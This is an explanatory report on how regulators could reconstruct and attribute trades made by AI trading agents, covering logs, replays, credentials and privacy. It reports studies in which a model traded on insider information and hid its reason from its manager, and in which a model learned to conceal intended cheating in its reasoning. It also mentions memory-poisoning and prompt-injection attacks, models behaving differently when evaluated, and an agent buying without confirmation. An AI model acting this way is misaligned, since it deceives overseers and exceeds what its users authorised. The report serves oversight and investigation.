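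The agency can still subpoena code during an investigation, but it lost quicker access and a specific requirement that firms keep the code and a history of changes to it. Those records would have been valuable in a case like Knight's, where the decisive change was seven years old.

Source code would reveal much less about an AI agent. The software that connects a language model to a broker may contain no rule about when to sell. That choice depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text the model has just read. A regulator could not read the reason for a sale from the weights, so investigators need a record of the particular run. A regulator that held the weights would also have to protect them, and they are far more attractive to thieves than an order router.

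### What an agent's log would need

Suppose the dentist tells her agent to sell her 1,500 shares in a company if it issues a profit warning. The agent finds a warning from 2024, mistakes it for a new one and sells. To explain this sale as precisely as the SEC explained Knight's, an investigator would need at least six kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show here | Who is likely to hold it |
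|:---|:---|:---|
| Model version and settings | Whether other users of this version had the same problem | Model provider |
| Prompts, including the software's own instructions and saved memory | What the dentist asked for | Customer, model provider, maker of the agent software |
| Retrieved data | Whether the article's date was visible to the model | Agent software, and the model provider if it processed the text |
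| Tool calls and their results | What the agent checked before selling | Broker for its own tools, agent software for the rest |
| Permissions | Whether the dentist had turned approvals off | Broker |
| Orders sent | The size, price and time of the sale | Broker |

The broker may have only the last two records and part of the fourth if the agent is an outside one. If the agent is built into the broker's own app, the broker could keep nearly all of them, although the model provider would still know the most about the model.

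The records also need a shared reference, created with the customer's instruction and attached to every later step. Without one, the provider may file the conversation under one number and the broker may file the order under another, leaving an investigator to match them by time and content. Linked identifiers serve much the same purpose when the SEC follows an order between brokers.

Retrieved data are easy to lose, so an agent's log has to contain the text as the model received it. AFM gives the example of a false post in April 2025, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, about a pause in American tariffs. The S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes, before the White House denied the rumour. If an agent traded on such a post and its log kept only the web address, the evidence would be lost when the author edited or deleted the post.

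An agent's action can be caused by something saved in its memory weeks earlier. AFM describes research in which attackers planted malicious instructions in the long-term memory of crypto-trading agents, which could later cause the agents to make unauthorised transfers. The owner's prompt on the day of the transfer would look innocent, so an investigator would need to know when each item entered the agent's memory and where it came from.

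AFM proposes minimum records for learning algorithms, covering model versions, retraining, changes to the program's objective and human interventions. It notes that EU rules already require firms engaged in algorithmic trading to be able to reconstruct their decisions afterwards. A firm may be unable to do so if its model provider will not supply logs, version histories or source data, so AFM wants contracts to guarantee access to them. A bank can realistically negotiate such a contract, but a small customer, such as a dentist, has to accept the provider's standard terms.

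### Why a replay may give a different answer

An engineer could have given Power Peg the same order repeatedly and watched it fail in the same way. An AI agent may not repeat itself even with a complete log, partly because language models usually choose their words at random from a set of likely ones. The model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score *z*. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

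P(token i) = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of e^(zⱼ ÷ T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. If the only realistic choices are "sell", with a score of 2, and "hold", with a score of 1, the model sells in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 88% at 0.5. An investigator who reran the agent once at a temperature of 1 would have a 27% chance of seeing it hold the shares.

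Small differences also accumulate because an agent makes many choices before it trades. If each of ten steps comes out the same way 95% of the time, a replay follows the original path about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

A model can give different answers to the same request even at zero temperature, a setting that should make it always choose the highest-scoring token. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers differed because the arithmetic varied slightly with the number of requests that the computer processed together. After they rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers matched, although the model ran more slowly. Providers could therefore offer exact replays of runs at zero temperature, and of runs that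 use random sampling if they also recorded the random numbers.

Even then, the provider may have retired the version of the model she needs. The dentist could not rerun a retired model herself, so she would need the provider to have kept it and to be willing to run it.

To keep inputs from changing, a replay should give the model the recorded search results and prices instead of fetching new ones. But if the replayed agent checks a second news site that the original never visited, the log won't contain the page it requests. The investigator then has to invent the page, find an archived copy or stop the replay there.

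AFM also raises the possibility that models sometimes comply with rules because they recognise that they are being evaluated. An agent that notices old prices or a simulated broker might behave more carefully in the replay than it did with real money.

For these reasons a replay is most useful as a controlled comparison. The investigator could run the dentist's agent 100 times with the old article and 100 times with the article removed. Suppose it sells in 82 runs with the article and four without. About four of the 82 sales would be expected anyway, so the chance that the article was necessary for the real sale is at least:

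(0.82 − 0.04) ÷ 0.82 = 95%

Replaying an agent's decision without one of its inputs applies the but-for test to that input instead of to a trader. The result is only as reliable as the replay, since a different model version might give very different numbers.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it sold would take much less computation than running it 200 times, but the agent could give a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation was true. When it answers, the model has the text of the conversation to work from, but no record of the calculations that produced the sale.

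*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 managed investments for a fictional company. The company was doing badly, and the model's manager wanted better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, although the manager had made clear that the company did not approve of insider trading. The model traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. In about 90% of those runs, it hid the real reason in its report to the manager, typically crediting its own market analysis.

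GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers designed the scenario to tempt it, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same. The experiment is still a useful warning about which records to trust. The model reasoned about the tip in a scratchpad that the manager could not see, but left it out of its report. An investigator would have got the model's reason wrong from the report alone, but could have found it in the scratchpad.

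Reasoning written before a trade is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but training can make it less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they penalised it for revealing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and still often cheated. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's conduct had improved.

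Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning. An investigator should ask the provider how it trained the model, because a clean log is weaker evidence of good behaviour if training has discouraged the model from mentioning bad behaviour. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit details.

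The AFM cites research in which models under pressure left out relevant details or rationalised questionable actions while still appearing helpful and compliant. Its advice to check language-model output against the source data before using it as evidence therefore applies to an agent's explanations as well as to surveillance reports.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the dentist's agent attributes its order to an article about a profit warning, the investigator can check when the agent opened the article. The explanation is false if the agent had already sent the order. Otherwise, rerunning the agent without the article is a better test of whether the article mattered than the agent's explanation.

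### Unanswered questions in Washington

American regulators have not settled who must keep these records when a customer connects an outside agent. Democratic members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about such agents on 23 June. They pointed to disclosures in which brokers say they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and warned that the output of generative AI can be hard to reproduce and audit. Several of their 13 questions bear directly on attribution:

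- Does the SEC require or recommend transaction logs, approval procedures, or limits on funding and order size?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent change the broker's duties, including supervision and record-keeping?
- Must agents, or the people who provide or control them, keep records of trades and recommendations?
- What liability do AI developers have, and when must they register with the SEC?
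- Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents will act on false information or on prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads?

The question of the broker's duties matters most for an investigation. A broker can state in a disclaimer that it does not monitor its customers' agents, but the disclaimer cannot by itself cancel a legal duty. If the existing record-keeping rules cover an agent's messages to the broker, the broker must keep them regardless of its disclaimer. If the rules cover only the resulting orders, the tool calls that explain those orders could lawfully disappear.

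The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports no public response as of 13 August. A personal blog is weak evidence that no reply exists, and agencies sometimes answer members of Congress privately.

In May, before the letter, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they used. This general principle is clear enough when a broker builds an agent into its own app. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is much less clear who "deployed" an agent when a developer supplied it, a customer connected it and a broker provided the account.

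FINRA's guidance has become more specific over the past year, but it mostly covers agents that brokers use in their own work. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. According to Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks*, the report also mentioned storing logs of prompts and outputs. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, listed trade execution among the uses that firms were beginning to explore. It warned that complicated, multi-step reasoning could make outcomes hard to trace, and stated that the article itself created no new requirements.

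The 2027 report, published in December 2026, goes further. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The last suggestion is striking because some brokers invite customers to connect agents to trade. A broker could block that access for every agent on its own staff's computers and still receive thousands of orders a day from its customers' agents.

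### Credentials that link an agent to a person

Logs explain an order after something has gone wrong. A credential can establish in advance whose agent sent it. The usual method relies on a pair of digital keys: a private key creates a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. For the dentist it might work like this:

1. The broker confirms her identity, as it already does when she opens an account.
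2. Her agent software creates a pair of keys and sends the broker the public one.
3. The broker signs a statement linking that key to her customer code. It includes limits, such as shares only, no more than $2,000 a day, until the end of the year.
4. The software signs each order with the private key.
5. The broker checks the signature and the limits before it accepts the order. It can cancel the credential at any time.

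If the broker attached a code from the credential to each order, an exchange could see that an agent had sent the order but would not see the dentist's name. A regulator with good reason could ask the broker who she was.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agent credentials on existing login standards, using three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent and one records what the user has authorised it to do. Keeping these separate would help an investigator, because the user could switch models or reduce the agent's permissions without changing who was responsible for it.

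AFM would assign every agent that can place, change, route or cancel orders a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agents it created would inherit its regulatory status, so the dentist would still be responsible if her agent passed a task to a copy of itself. The broker would also need to count the copies' orders against a single daily limit. Otherwise, three copies with a limit of $2,000 each could trade $6,000 a day.

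A credential of this kind does not establish which model chose the order, because any program with the private key can produce a valid signature. To establish that, the model provider would also have to sign something, such as a receipt with the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the input and output. Investigators could then use the broker's credential as evidence of who was responsible and the provider's receipt as evidence of what made the decision.

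Dedicated accounts for agents, such as Robinhood's, are a cheaper alternative because they use ordinary logins and need no new technology. However, the broker usually doesn't tell the exchange that an order came from such an account.

### Registries and payment networks

A public registry can make an agent's identity visible beyond one broker. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in 2025, gives each agent a numbered entry in the form of a blockchain token. The entry links to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Separate registries hold the results of outside checks and feedback from those who have dealt with the agent.

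The blockchain records which address owns each entry and when ownership changes, which could help establish who controlled an agent on a particular day. But the standard does not require anyone to verify the name of the person behind an address. The registry also cannot guarantee that an agent works as described, and somebody could register 50 agents and have them praise one another.

Payment companies start from customers they have already identified. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (2025) lets a shopping agent sign its requests to an online shop, so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) adds a signed record of the customer's wishes, called a mandate. If the customer will be away when the agent buys something, the mandate sets the conditions in advance.

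A mandate would have been very useful in the dentist's case. If she had signed an instruction to sell only after a profit warning issued since 1 December 2026, anyone could see that a sale based on a 2024 warning fell outside it, without reading her whole conversation with the agent. A mandate works less well for an instruction to buy whichever chip maker looks most oversold, because no simple check can establish whether the agent obeyed.

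The difference between letting an agent use an account and approving a particular purchase already matters in shopping. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton, a Bank of England employee, describes how a journalist's AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking him to confirm. The payment record would show a purchase through an account he had let the agent use, while a signed mandate could also show whether he had approved that purchase.

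Denton suggests that regulators could require agent-controlled wallets to be registered, cap the value of agents' payments and cut off agents in high-risk situations. He argues that a few banks and payment networks handle most transactions, so controls there could work without being perfect. The argument also applies to share trading, which depends on brokers and exchanges. It applies less well to cryptocurrency, although Denton notes that agents would still deal with regulated companies when they converted coins into ordinary money.

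### Undeclared agents and stolen keys

Credentials identify only the agents whose owners declare them, and people planning to manipulate a market have the least reason to declare theirs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 trading agents have credentials, but only one of the ten that manipulate prices does. The system would cover 95% of agents but only 10% of the manipulators. As with algorithm tags, a missing credential would be poor evidence that a human sent the order.

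Brokers could refuse automated orders that lack a credential, but they would first have to recognise the orders as automated, which is difficult when agents are rare and trade slowly. AFM warns that greater autonomy could encourage people to set up unauthorised trading routes outside the usual brokers and exchanges. Strict rules for declared agents might make those routes more attractive.

Credentials are much more promising for tracing accidents than for catching manipulators. If 300 customers' agents all misread the same headline, their owners have no reason to hide the agents. With credentials and signed receipts from the model providers, an exchange could find out within minutes whether the selling agents shared a model, and could pause the affected agents without stopping everyone else's trading.

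Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because they produce convincing evidence against the wrong person. Almazora reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in criminals using stolen logins to take over customers' accounts. Increasingly, they also steal brokers' logins to the platforms of clearing firms, which process trades for other brokers. One such login opens every account the broker handles, and the thieves use those accounts to push up the prices of small companies' shares or thinly traded options. If the private key of the dentist's agent is stored on her computer, a thief who takes over the computer can sign orders as the agent.

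Credentials that expire within hours, low trading limits and keys locked inside a secure chip would all reduce the damage. But a valid signature would still show only that somebody or something used the key. As in the Binance theft, an investigator would need other records to find out who or what it was.

### Privacy and cost

Complete logs would reveal far more about customers than their trades do. The dentist might tell her agent to sell enough shares to pay for a divorce or medical treatment, and the agent might read her email to find the bill. A central database of such conversations would be a much more attractive target than the names and addresses that the SEC removed from its audit trail.

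One way to reduce this risk is to leave the logs with the companies that already hold them and give an outside body only their fingerprints. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes. Each new fingerprint can include the one before it:

Fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁ combined with recordₙ)

If the broker deposits the latest fingerprint with a regulator every evening and later rewrites an entry from that morning, the fingerprints will no longer match. The regulator learns nothing about the dentist unless it opens an investigation and asks for the records. The fingerprints do not show that an entry was true or complete when the broker made it, and they cannot restore a deleted log.

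Storage would be cheap. Robinhood customers' agents used the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day in September 2026. If each use produced ten kilobytes of text, a year's records would total about 110 terabytes and cost roughly $2,200 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Keeping everything the model read at each step might multiply the cost by ten or more, which a large broker could still easily afford.

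For brokers and model providers, most of the expense would come from agreeing on a common reference for each order, protecting sensitive conversations for years, keeping retired models working and paying people to answer investigators' requests. Large companies could spread these costs across millions of customers, but a small broker or a developer of free agent software might stop supporting trading. A reasonable compromise would be to require short logs and a credential for every agent that can trade, and full records for those that manage large sums or share a model with thousands of others.
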